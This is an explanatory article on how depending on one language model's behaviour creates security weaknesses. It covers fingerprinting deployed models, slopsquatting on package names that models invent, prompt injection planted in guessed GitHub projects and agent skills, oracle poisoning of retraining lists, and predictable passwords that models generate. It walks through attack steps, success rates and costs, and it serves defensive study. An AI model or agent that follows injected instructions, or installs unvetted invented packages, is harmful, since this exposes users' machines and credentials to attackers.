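# Model dependency as a security vulnerability: how reliance on one model's behaviour creates exploitable weaknesses

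## What it means for a system to depend on one model's behaviour

Many companies now build products on a language model, an AI model that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next token (a piece of text). Most pay a supplier for access through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the model and receive text back. In a hypothetical example, a bank puts a chat assistant on its website, connects it to the account database, and writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The prompt forbids the assistant to discuss any account except the user's own. In testing, the model refuses every request for a stranger's balance, so the bank adds no other check.

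The privacy of those accounts now depends on how one model responds to certain requests. A system has a model dependency when its security relies on a particular model behaving in a particular way. Here the behaviour is refusal, in which a model, or a filter around it, declines to answer or ends its response. The bank also has what security writers would call a safety boundary, which separates what a deployed system will do from what it will not. The model's training sets this boundary, and no program code enforces it.

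Attackers can exploit a dependency when it rests on a behavioural regularity, which is something a model does predictably enough for an outsider to learn by querying it. Refusals are regularities, and so are habits that look harmless. For instance, models asked for programming help tend to invent the same non-existent software packages. In a practice called slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package under one of those names so that people or AI agents install it.

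By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the language model access that businesses bought (Tully and colleagues, cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026). Each company sells several models in several versions, so this figure overstates how many customers rely on the same model behaviour.

### Guarantees and habits

In its *API Overview*, OpenAI promises to avoid breaking changes to its interface, its own client libraries and its model families where it reasonably can. But it warns that the behaviour of a model's output is "subject to change" between snapshots (dated releases of the model). It advises developers to run their own tests and to use a pinned version, a fixed release that an application keeps using until its developer changes it.

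A single feature can combine behaviour that the supplier guarantees with behaviour that developers have only observed. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that when a filter stops one of Anthropic's Claude models in the middle of an answer, the API returns a documented signal that marks the response as a refusal. A developer can write software that relies on this signal. But the developer learns by trial which requests trigger it, and the supplier may change which ones do in the next release.

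Developers usually come to rely on a model's habits without deciding to. A developer writes a prompt, sees that the model always answers in the same format, and builds the next piece of software to read that format. The product then works only if the format stays the same. NHIMG's *Behavioral Coupling*, an entry in an industry glossary, gives the example of a security team's assistant that returns incident reports in a fixed data format. A new model accepts the same prompt but puts a sentence of prose before the data, and the automated process that reads the reports fails. Software engineers have seen the same problem with ordinary interfaces. When a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whether or not anyone promised it. A language model has far more of these behaviours than most software, including its tone, the examples it tends to use and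 its tendency to avoid certain subjects.

A broken format is easier to notice because something stops working. When the model answers a request it should have refused, the answer is fluent and well-formed, so the bank's software has no reason to treat it as an error. Pinning the model version helps with only part of this problem. It preserves the behaviour the developer tested, but also makes that behaviour easier for anyone to study because it doesn't change.

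### Supplier failures and ordinary bugs

A company can also depend on a model's supplier staying in business and online. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), on the regulation of British financial firms, lists availability incidents alongside correlated failures, systematic biases and exploited vulnerabilities as events that would affect every firm using the same model at once. Grouping them makes sense for planning, but the remedies differ. If the supplier goes offline, the bank's assistant stops, and a second supplier on standby would restore it. If the model's refusals fail, the assistant keeps running and gives out account balances it should withhold, and switching to a standby model would mean relying on refusals that nobody at the bank has tested.

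Ordinary bugs don't depend on the model. If the bank's web server lets any visitor download the account database, that hole stays open whichever model the bank uses. A rough test for model dependency is whether the weakness would move, shrink or vanish if the model were replaced and everything else stayed the same. Many real weaknesses have both kinds of cause. The bank's assistant is dangerous partly because of the model's behaviour and partly because someone gave it access to every account.

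### From one model to many targets

An attack on a model dependency has four steps. The attacker identifies the model behind a product, studies that model using few resources, prepares something that exploits a regularity in its behaviour, and uses it against every system that shares the regularity.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, explain why identifying the model makes it much easier to find inputs that work against it. An attacker who experiments on the bank's own assistant faces message limits and may set off an alarm. Once the attacker knows the model, they can experiment through the supplier's public API, where the bank can't see them. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the numbers that make it up, the attacker can download a copy and search for effective inputs while observing all of the model's internal calculations.

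The attacker often prepares a prompt injection, which is text planted in material a model reads, such as a web page, email or support ticket, so that the model acts on it as if it were an instruction. In a simulated application, Pasquini and colleagues first identified the model version and then used an optimisation method to build an injection fitted to that version.

Some attackers don't need to know which companies use which model. An attacker can register a package name that a model has invented and put a malicious package under that name in a public registry. Any product whose model produces the name will then direct its users to that package.

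### Identifying a model from its answers

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Most of the models that Pasquini and colleagues tested could not correctly name themselves. Several named a competitor, as when openchat_3.5 identified itself as ChatGPT. This error usually arises because developers train one model on another's outputs. A system prompt can also supply a false name.

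LLMmap identifies a model by asking questions whose answers differ as much as possible between model versions, but as little as possible when one version runs under different system prompts and settings. Questions about a model's training data meet the first criterion well, since even made-up answers tend to be particular to one model. Harmful requests meet both, because each model has its own way of phrasing a refusal, which stays the same under almost any system prompt. The refusals that the bank relies on for protection therefore also help to reveal which model it is using.

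The tool sends eight questions, converts each question and answer into a list of numbers, and passes the lists to a small neural network that identifies the model. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on simulated applications that varied in system prompt, randomness and surrounding framework, then tested it on configurations that shared none of those elements with the training set. It identified the correct version out of 42 in 95.3% of cases. With only three questions, accuracy was about 90%. Accuracy was 81% for a model that the network had never trained on but whose signature the researchers had added to the database.

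This is hard to defend against. The same researchers simulated an application that replaced any answer containing a model's name or a typical refusal phrase, and accuracy fell by more than half. When they switched to other kinds of questions, accuracy returned to near its original level. An application that tried to block every revealing kind of question would be able to answer little of what its customers ask.

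Later methods are simpler. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same few replies, but a model that gives an unusual answer tends to repeat it. If it says "petrichor" where the others say "lavender", it will probably say "petrichor" next time. Parikh counted how often each model gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, the method adds up the logarithms of each candidate's frequencies for the answers received and picks the candidate with the highest total. A small constant in the calculation prevents one unfamiliar word from ruling a candidate out. The method identified the exact model 54.5% of the time with ten answers, 92.5% with forty and 98.4% with ninety-six, compared with 1.1% for random guessing.

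Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, collected answers only one token long from 165 models. These answers identified a model's documented family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Checking whether a model is the one its seller claims was easier. False alarms and missed substitutions each occurred 7.3% of the time at the setting where the two rates are equal. *AdaptPrint* (2026) describes a method that builds new questions from previous answers. It outperformed earlier techniques across a range of system prompts and settings.

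Some signals of a model's lineage are unreliable. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether the number of tokens an API reports for a given message reveals the model's family. The method worked perfectly on the data used to develop it, but on new data it could assess only half of the cases, and among those it recognised only half of the true relatives.

Identifying the model inside a product can also be harder than identifying a model on its own. Parikh mostly questioned models with no system prompt. In a trial with fourteen models, a one-line system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Parikh also cites work by Chen and colleagues in which one sentence about tone cut the detection of copied models from 0.978 to 0.547. A bank's assistant that is restricted to banking may decline to name a smell. LLMmap's simulated applications come closer to real products,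 but its creators deliberately did not test it on applications outside their control. The published accuracies are therefore best read as what a patient attacker could achieve against a product that answers fairly freely.

Defenders can also use fingerprinting. When Parikh audited 96 endpoints (points of access to a model) from various hosting companies, 92 matched the advertised model. One sold as Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, was serving Google's Gemma 4. A company that rented that endpoint would have unknowingly depended on Gemma 4's behaviour.

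### What it costs to attack many systems at once

The audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20, so identification costs almost nothing. Study and preparation cost more, but the attacker pays for them once. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that finding and testing an exploitable habit costs $20,000 and delivering the attack costs another $1 per deployment (each separate product or installation in use).

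| Deployments that share the habit | Study cost per deployment | Total cost per deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,000 | $2,001 |
| 1,000 | $20 | $21 |
| 100,000 | $0.20 | $1.20 |

If the attacker gains $5 on average from each deployment attacked, the first two rows lose money and the third makes a large profit. The break-even point is 5,000 deployments, which is $20,000 divided by the $4 left over from each one. The individual deployments are the same in every row. A small firm whose data is worth too little to justify a dedicated attack can become worth attacking because thousands of other firms chose the same model.

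### The monoculture argument

Computer security had this debate in 2003, when Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and several other specialists published a position paper on the danger of monoculture, a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them. They were writing about Microsoft Windows. In *Monoculture* (2003), a magazine column by Geer with a reply by Dave Aucsmith, Geer concentrated on cascades, in which an attack turns each victim into a new attacker. Cascades run fastest when all machines are identical, because the attacking program can attack each one in the same way and only has to find the next. Geer concluded that only a diversity of platforms would be enough protection.

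Most attacks on model habits do not spread from victim to victim, so the argument about cascades applies only weakly to them, but the argument about the attacker's investment applies well. In *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, a workshop report on the US Air Force's plan to standardise its desktop computers, Birman and Schneider (2008) noted that a single attacker could do considerable damage to identical systems with a smaller investment than diverse systems would require.

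Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI in the second *International AI Safety Report*. They write that a small number of models underpins applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a single vulnerability can cause failures in several sectors at once. They add that models from separate developers may also share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. If so, buying from a different supplier gives less protection than it appears to. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* by finding the smallest number of distinct attacks needed to break a chosen share of a group of models.

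The 2003 paper drew good replies from critics, and later from Schneier, one of its signatories. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) points out that machines running the same software still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of the more than one billion computers it could in principle have infected. Products built on one model similarly differ in their system prompts, filters and permissions. If the attack in the illustration worked on only one in a hundred of the 100,000 deployments, each success would cost the attacker $120. Schneier also thought that the benefits of diversity were easy to overrate, since two systems are little better than one and a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts. Aucsmith objected to Geer's argument on grounds of cost, arguing that an airline does not fly as many types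 of aircraft as possible in case one has a design fault.

Birman and Schneider's verdict is more useful than either camp's because it distinguishes between kinds of attack. They believed that attackers most commonly get in through configuration mistakes, and standardising on one setup that experts have locked down protects against those. But it also makes attacks on flaws in the shared software worse. By that reasoning, a company that replaces a badly configured model with a popular one that has careful defaults may well become safer overall, even though it joins a larger group that attackers could hit by discovering a single flaw.

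The strongest objection for AI is that a shared component can be repaired for everyone at once. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) made this point about Windows, noting that a blighted potato crop is lost, whereas software makers respond to a worm by working on a patch. The objection is stronger for hosted models because the supplier can change one service without customers having to install anything. Frichette reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had used this approach to deal with a published test string that made Claude stop responding wherever it appeared.

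A test string, however, is about the easiest thing to repair. A trained habit is harder because no single line of code produces it, and changing it can disturb other habits that customers rely on. Bengio and colleagues note that fixes after deployment disrupt operations and that current measures have limited effect. A repair released as a new model version also doesn't reach applications still pinned to the old one, and a supplier can't change the copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded. Central repair is a real advantage of sharing a model, but how much it helps depends on the habit and on how the model reaches its users.

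Four questions therefore apply to each case of model dependency:

- What exactly did the system rely on, and had anyone promised it?
- Who could learn the habit, and with what access?
- How many systems share it, including systems built on other models?
- Who can repair it, and does the repair reach the systems already in use?

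## Invented package names that attackers register

Programmers rarely write all of a program's code themselves. They install packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published for a particular job, such as reading PDF files. Most Python packages come from a public registry named PyPI (the Python Package Index), and most JavaScript packages come from another named npm. When a programmer types `pip install` or `npm install` followed by a package's name, a program called a package manager looks up the name in the registry, then downloads and installs the code.

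Both registries give an unused name to whoever claims it first. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish a package and that neither registry reviews first uploads. A package's name therefore doesn't show who published it. Attackers have exploited this for years through typosquatting, in which they register misspellings of popular package names and wait for someone to mistype.

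Language models give attackers new names to register by recommending packages that don't exist, an error that researchers call package hallucination. If nobody has registered the name, the error does little harm, because the install command fails and the programmer looks for something else. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers the invented name first, so the command installs the attacker's package.

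### How the attack works

Churilov divides the attack into six steps:

1. The attacker asks one or more models for code many times and notes which package names in the answers are missing from the registry.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under each of those names.
3. Later, a developer asks the same model, or a related one, for help with a similar task.
4. The model writes code that relies on the invented name.
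5. The developer installs the package, and the package manager fetches the attacker's version.
6. The malicious code runs on the developer's machine.

The sixth step often happens during installation, before the developer has run the program, because a package can include a script that the package manager runs automatically. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article from the security company Aikido, Durnas writes that these scripts generally steal whatever credentials they find, such as the keys to a company's cloud services. Some packages download the harmful code from another server as they install, so a simple scan of the package finds nothing.

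The attacker never has to contact the developer or break into anything. Churilov estimates that questioning five models cost about $1,160, and registering a package name is free. The developers rely on every package a model names being real, which no supplier has promised.

### When an agent installs the package

A person can ask where an unfamiliar package name came from before installing it. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by issuing commands itself, may have permission to install packages with nobody watching. If it installs an attacker's package, the attacker's code runs wherever the agent is working. *PackMonitor* (2026) lists stolen data, unauthorised network access and damage to later stages of software development among the possible results. Once somebody has registered the name, the installation also no longer fails, which would have given the agent a reason to try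 another package.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that the problem extends beyond packages. Users who ask a coding assistant to copy a project from the code-sharing site GitHub usually give only the project's name. The full address also includes the owner's account name, which the model often guesses wrongly. An attacker can register the guessed address and place a prompt injection in the project's files. The researchers used the same method with skills, which are files of instructions that users add to AI assistants.

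The tests used real products, with harmless content in place of a real attack. Windsurf, a coding assistant, fetched the planted project in all 20 trials and carried out its instructions in 13. GitHub Copilot fetched it in 7 of 20 trials and carried out the instructions in all 7. The full attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials across the coding assistants, and in 40% to 100% across three assistants that install skills. The coding trials centred on one recent project whose owner the models tended to get wrong, so the coding figures reflect a well-chosen target rather than an average request.

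### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of invented package names. It appeared at USENIX Security in 2025, but the models it covers date from 2023 and early 2024, so its rates are out of date.

The researchers gave 16 models two sets of programming requests. One set came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a model wrote the other from the descriptions of popular packages. The 16 models produced 576,000 samples of code in Python and JavaScript. Only 7% of the output contained an explicit install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code required and which would help with the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from a list of all the packages in the registry.

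Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% were of packages the models had invented, under 205,474 different names. The average rate of invention was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

An attacker needs invented names that the model will produce again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared in all ten repeats, and in 39% it never reappeared. An attacker can easily tell these two groups apart by repeating the requests.

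The researchers also found that restricting a model to its most probable tokens did not reduce the number of invented names. If the names were unlucky random choices, this should have helped. Often the invented name seems to be the answer the model considers most likely, which would explain why it returns so reliably. (Models also repeat themselves when someone asks them for a random password.)

Most of the names did not look like misspellings. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were one or two character changes away from a real package, while 48.6% were at least six changes away. Deleted packages made up 0.17% of the names, and 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the models had suggested for Python code.

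Of the invented names, 81% were also each unique to one of the 16 models. Even models from the same family, which presumably shared much of their training data, invented different names. An attacker who studied one model in 2024 would therefore have learned fairly little about the others.

### The 2026 replication

Churilov gave the same requests to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Version 4 of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in earlier versions, but some of the old figures still circulate.

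The earlier versions compared names with lists of packages from 2025, so they counted some newer packages as invented. They also confused the names that programs import with the names of packages. A Python program that contains the line `import cv2` is correct, but the package that supplies this code is called `opencv-python`. Anyone who checks only for a package called `cv2` will misjudge some correct programs.

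For version 4, Churilov removed import names that belonged to known packages and checked the remaining candidates against the live registries. Each registry had to report a name missing through two separate services, in two rounds of checks at least twelve hours apart. Churilov also counted a name as invented if somebody registered it only after the model had produced it.

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with at least one invented name | Requests refused or left without usable code |
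|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in the first column and the lowest in the second. It gave no usable code for almost a third of the requests, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package.

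The most visible change since 2024 is that DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model tested, invented package names at a rate within the range of the commercial models. Churilov did not test small open models, which many people run on their own machines and which may still behave as they did in 2024. Every model tested also invented more names in Python than in JavaScript, whereas the 2024 models did the opposite on average.

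Churilov concludes that the best models have stayed at roughly the level of the best commercial models of 2024, but the comparison is loose. Spracklen and colleagues took most of their package names from follow-up questions, including one that asked the model to recommend packages, while Churilov took names only from install commands and import lines in a single answer. A model may well invent more names when asked for recommendations. The requests have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would lower their rates of invented names.

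These rates may not hold for the newer models released since April. The tested models also could not look anything up, and an agent that searches the registry before it answers could do better. The identity of one tested model is uncertain, because DeepSeek offers no pinned version and its service sometimes returned a different model's label during the study.

### How far the invented names overlap

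An attacker gains more from a name that several models invent, because one malicious package can then reach the users of all of them. Churilov measured this with Jaccard overlap, which is the number of names on both of two lists divided by the number of different names on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one model invents ten names and another invents twelve, and four names are on both lists. Together they invented 18 different names, so the overlap is 4/18, or 0.22. The overlap ranges from 0, for lists with no names in common, to 1, for identical lists.

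The average across the ten pairs of models was 0.219, almost the same as in the example. If two models invented the same number of names, a score of 0.219 would mean that each shared about 36% of its names with the other. The highest score, 0.342, was between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which shared 344 names.

All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study, but by Churilov's counts they make up 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. An attacker with a short list of shared names could cover a large part of what these models invent without knowing which model any developer uses.

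The registries' rules block some of these names. Four of the npm names begin with a prefix that belongs to an existing organisation, so outsiders can't use them. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the npm names. When Churilov sent the earlier, longer list to PyPI's security team, they replied that their rules allowed 41 of the listed names to be registered. Nobody has repeated the PyPI assessment for the corrected list.

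### Why different models invent the same name

The first of two causes Churilov suggests is shared training data. Developers train different models on many of the same public tutorials and forum posts, which often refer to a package by an informal name or by the name in its import line. If the wrong name appears often enough in its training data, a model may later give it as the name of a package to install.

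The second is that models extend naming conventions too far. For instance, the web framework Ember has modules whose names look exactly like npm package names, but they are available only as part of Ember's main package. A model that has learned how npm names usually look may put a module's name in an install command. Two models could make this mistake without having read the same page.

The evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributes. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have an overlap of only 0.176, close to the lowest of any pair, although models from the same developer would be expected to overlap most if shared data were the only cause. Spracklen and colleagues found similar differences within model families in 2024. Shared data could still explain the 104 names that every model invents. Searching public web pages from before the models' release would help, because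 names that seldom appear there would point towards the second cause.

Under either explanation, one supplier can't remove a shared name from the other suppliers' models.

### How many names people registered

Most predictions of harm have started from the number of invented names. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of their research, argues that with tens of millions of code completions, even a rate well below 1% would produce tens of thousands of invented packages a day. But an invented name can't hurt anyone until somebody registers it, and Churilov measured how often that happens.

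The opportunity came when Churilov accidentally published the list of shared names on 30 April 2026, one day after sending it to PyPI and Socket in confidence. The list stayed public until 7 November. If attackers look for such lists, they should have registered the published names more often than similar names that stayed private.

Before checking any registrations, Churilov wrote down a plan to compare the shared names, which had been published, with private names that exactly four of the five models had invented. The two groups were matched by length and by how often the names appeared. None of the 87 published names in this comparison had been registered, while 2 of the 101 private ones had. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of publication on the registration rate runs from a fall of 6.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5.

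This is weak evidence that publication is harmless. With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only a jump from about 1% to about 10.5%. The list may also have gone mostly unnoticed, since Churilov knows of 20 downloads of the archive that contained it and one public copy.

Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. Someone registered one of these names with malware after the models had suggested it, and npm later removed the package. Two other packages were empty. Churilov did not inspect the files in the remaining 22, so some of those could also be malicious. Others may belong to researchers protecting a name or to developers who liked it.

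The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the study began. npm had already put harmless placeholders under 13 of these names, which keeps attackers from using them again. Models therefore go on recommending a name after a registry has removed the malicious package behind it. This history alone doesn't show that attackers chose the names because models invent them, since ordinary typosquatters could have picked some of the same ones.

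### Incidents and demonstrations

The best-known cases are demonstrations by researchers. According to Durnas, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed in early 2024 that models kept recommending `huggingface-cli`, a Python package that did not exist. Lanyado registered an empty package under that name, and people downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. The Chinese technology company Alibaba had copied the faulty install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

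Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traces how one invented package name spread. In October 2025, somebody published 47 AI-written skills for coding agents, apparently without reviewing them. At least two included instructions to run `react-codeshift`, a package that did not exist. Its name combines those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Other people copied the skills, and by January 2026 the name appeared in 237 projects on GitHub.

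Eriksen registered the package as a harmless placeholder and watched the downloads. There were about 74 on the first day, which is normal because automatic scanners and copying services fetch every new package. Those downloads usually stop soon afterwards, but this package continued to receive one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skills, which is plausible, although the downloaders can't be identified from download counts. Eriksen says only that the 237 projects referred to the package, whereas 張 (2026), in the Taiwanese news article *幽靈依賴*, reports that they all downloaded it automatically.

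Some real malware also has names that models could easily produce. Durnas describes `unused-imports`, a malicious npm package whose name shortens that of a genuine tool and which was still receiving 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas thinks slopsquatting is probably already happening, but says that Aikido can't prove what the attackers intended. In August 2026, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that attackers had published almost 800 malicious npm packages under plausible names in 48 hours. Attackers have other reasons to choose plausible names, so the resemblance to AI inventions doesn't establish that any of these names came from a model.

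The closest case to a complete attack comes from a second-hand report. Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, writes that an agent recommended an invented package to an engineer at the software company Softjourn, after an attacker had registered a malicious package under that name. The company requires staff to check every package an AI recommends. The engineer saw that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install it.

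Some cases that people describe as slopsquatting work differently. The AI Incident Database includes a report that Google's AI search summary recommended a malicious npm package imitating a real one. The malicious package already existed, so the model repeated a name the attacker had chosen instead of inventing one. 張 describes a campaign linked to North Korea in which attackers wrote persuasive documentation so that models would recommend their packages. These attackers were trying to change what models recommend, whereas slopsquatters register names that models already tend to invent.

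None of these cases documents the full sequence, in which an attacker takes a name from a model, registers it and infects someone who followed the model's advice. Such an attack would be hard to recognise afterwards, because the victim's records would show an ordinary installation and few people keep the conversation that led to it.

### Why checking that a package exists is not enough

Checking that each name exists in the registry before installing it does not stop this attack. The check catches only invented names that nobody has registered, which would have failed to install anyway. Once an attacker has registered a name, the malicious package passes the check. Spracklen and colleagues rejected this defence in their original paper for that reason.

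Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, found a more ordinary problem, which is that a model may recommend a real package that does a different job. On 2 September 2026, Schipper looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of AI inventions, and all four existed on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. A developer would want `tabula-py` for that job. The package named `tabula` formats text tables, comes from an unrelated author and was last updated in 2012.

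A better check looks at the package's age, publisher and purpose. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) combined a registry lookup with a small statistical model that judges a package by ten features of its name and registry entry. Across 300 requests, 76% of runs produced code with no invented packages. Models invented packages in at most 10% of routine tasks, but in 40% to 73% of tasks designed to provoke them.

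A patient attacker can fake many of these signs. 張 describes another North Korean group, Lazarus, that published clean versions of its packages first and added malicious code later. One of the packages was downloaded more than 10,000 times before anyone flagged it. Spracklen and colleagues warn in their 2025 article that attackers can also write convincing documentation and set up a realistic project page.

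### Making models invent fewer names

Suppliers can instead try to change what the models produce. One method searches a database of real packages and adds the relevant ones to the request before the model answers. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared defenses on eight models and found that this method reduced the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, while some others increased it. *PackMonitor* monitors the model as it chooses tokens and aims to stop it from completing a name that isn't real. However, an attacker's package can still get onto whichever list supplies the real names.

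Retraining can lower the rate more, but it can also make the model worse at programming. In the 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model on answers with the invented packages removed. Its rate fell from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its score on a standard programming test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

A later method, described in *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of that damage. The model writes code, and the system compares the packages it names with a saved copy of PyPI's list. Training then makes the tokens in real names more likely and those in invented names less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model produced before. When a request stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process continues.

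On a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the rate fell from 21.23% to 2.56%, and the average programming score rose slightly. On a 16-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 27.75% to 6.13%, but the programming score dropped by about four points. The test used 40 rewordings of the 20 requests used in training, so it shows that the improvement survives rewording but is weaker evidence that it extends to new programming tasks.

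An attacker can also exploit this method by registering an invented name before the system consults the list. The system will then treat the name as real and train the model to recommend it more often. The researchers call this oracle poisoning and advise suppliers to audit the list first. Because an attacker who expected a supplier to retrain could choose which names to register, the share of affected names on an unaudited list could exceed Churilov's figure of about 1%, an average that includes names nobody was trying to exploit.

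Like any repair to a model, retraining also leaves pinned versions and downloaded open-weight copies unchanged.

### Reserving names and restricting installation

Registries can protect developers who use any model, including old ones, by refusing to give out the names that models invent. npm already rejects names that are too similar to existing packages, and PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names. Reserving whichever of the 104 shared names are still available would remove the most attractive targets in Churilov's study.

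It would still leave more than 2,000 other names from the same study, and future models will probably invent different ones. Registries could look for them in their logs, which record each attempt to install a package that doesn't exist. Those logs would be just as useful to an attacker, so registries would have to keep them private.

A company can protect itself without waiting for a registry or a supplier to act. Durnas recommends treating installation by an agent as a privileged operation, one that needs specific permission. Many companies also run an internal registry that contains only packages they have approved. If the package manager can use nothing else, an invented name produces an error even after an attacker has registered it on PyPI. Spracklen and colleagues recommend an internal registry in their 2025 article, but caution that it is only as good as the vetting of its packages.

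## Passwords and keys that models repeat

Some people ask a chatbot for a password instead of using a password manager. Coding agents also generate passwords, often without mentioning it, when they set up a database or a login page. In both cases, security depends on the model producing a value that nobody else can guess. No supplier has promised this, and language models do it badly for much the same reason they keep inventing the same package names.

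### What makes a password hard to guess

A secure password generator picks each character at random, with every possible character equally likely regardless of the earlier picks. Its randomness comes from a cryptographically secure random number generator, a program whose next output nobody can predict from its earlier ones.

Security engineers measure unpredictability as entropy, in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs, so 20 bits means 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, guesses. Suppose a generator chooses from 70 characters: the upper- and lower-case letters, the ten digits and eight symbols. Each character adds log₂(70), or about 6.13 bits, so a 16-character password has about 98 bits. An attacker testing a billion passwords a second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all.

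A language model chooses its tokens partly by chance, but it gives a few of them much higher probabilities than the rest. When somebody asks for a password, the model favours characters that make the result look strong, so the next person to ask is likely to get a similar password.

### Fifty requests to each model

In February 2026, the security company Irregular published *Vibe Password Generation*, a test of three leading models of the time. The researchers sent each model the request "Please generate a password" 50 times, each in a new conversation so that the model could not see its earlier answers.

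Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords in 50 attempts, and one of them came up 18 times. More than half began with a capital G. None of the 50 contained the same character twice, which may look random to a person but would practically never happen by chance, because only about 16% of truly random 16-character passwords have no repeated character.

The other two models rarely repeated a whole password. The published lists contain 49 different passwords from GPT-5.2 and 50 from Gemini 3 Flash. But nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with a lower-case v, and 41 of Gemini's began with K or k. Many passwords from the same model also shared long runs of characters.

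Password strength meters did not detect these patterns. Several rated one of Claude's passwords at around 100 bits, and another estimated that it would take centuries to crack. A meter scores each password on its own, by its length, its mix of characters and any familiar words, so it can't detect that the same model gives the same password to other people.

Irregular made two better estimates. For Claude, the researchers counted how often each character appeared at each position and applied the standard formula for average entropy, also called Shannon entropy:

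H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible character, and the sum covers all of them. The first character had about 2.08 bits instead of 6.13. The 16 positions together had about 27 bits, which is about 134 million guesses.

For GPT-5.2, the researchers used OpenAI's API to get the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step. The 20-character password they examined had about 20 bits of entropy, equivalent to roughly a million guesses, compared with more than 120 bits if it were random. Most of its characters had less than one bit each, making them easier to guess than a coin toss. The model had given the fifteenth character a probability of 99.7%.

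### Why average entropy flatters these passwords

Both estimates are averages, and an attacker doesn't guess in an average order. A sensible attacker starts with the likeliest password. Min-entropy measures how well a password resists that first guess, using only the probability of the most common value:

H_min = −log₂(p_max)

In Irregular's published counts, Claude's most common password appeared in 18 of 50 answers, or 36%. That gives a min-entropy of −log₂(0.36), or about 1.5 bits, a figure Irregular did not report. With only 50 answers, the true share could plausibly be from 24% to 50%, which would put the min-entropy between about 1 and 2 bits.

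A password generator can have high average entropy and still often produce a password that is easy to guess. Suppose a generator gives one fixed password 36% of the time and a perfectly random 98-bit password the rest of the time. Its average entropy is about 64 bits, but an attacker who knows the fixed password would get into more than a third of the accounts on the first attempt.

Even as an average, 27 bits is probably too high for Claude. The method adds up the entropy at each position as if the model chose each character independently, but the first few characters largely determine the rest. The published list supports this. Excluding the most common password, 32 remain, and three of those appeared twice. With 134 million equally likely values, the chance of even one repeat would be about four in a million.

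### Why a higher temperature does not help

Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model's output is weighted towards its most likely tokens. Irregular ran its main tests at 0.7, a common value. Claude's most frequent password appeared in all ten attempts at 0 and still appeared in two of ten at 1.0, the maximum for Claude.

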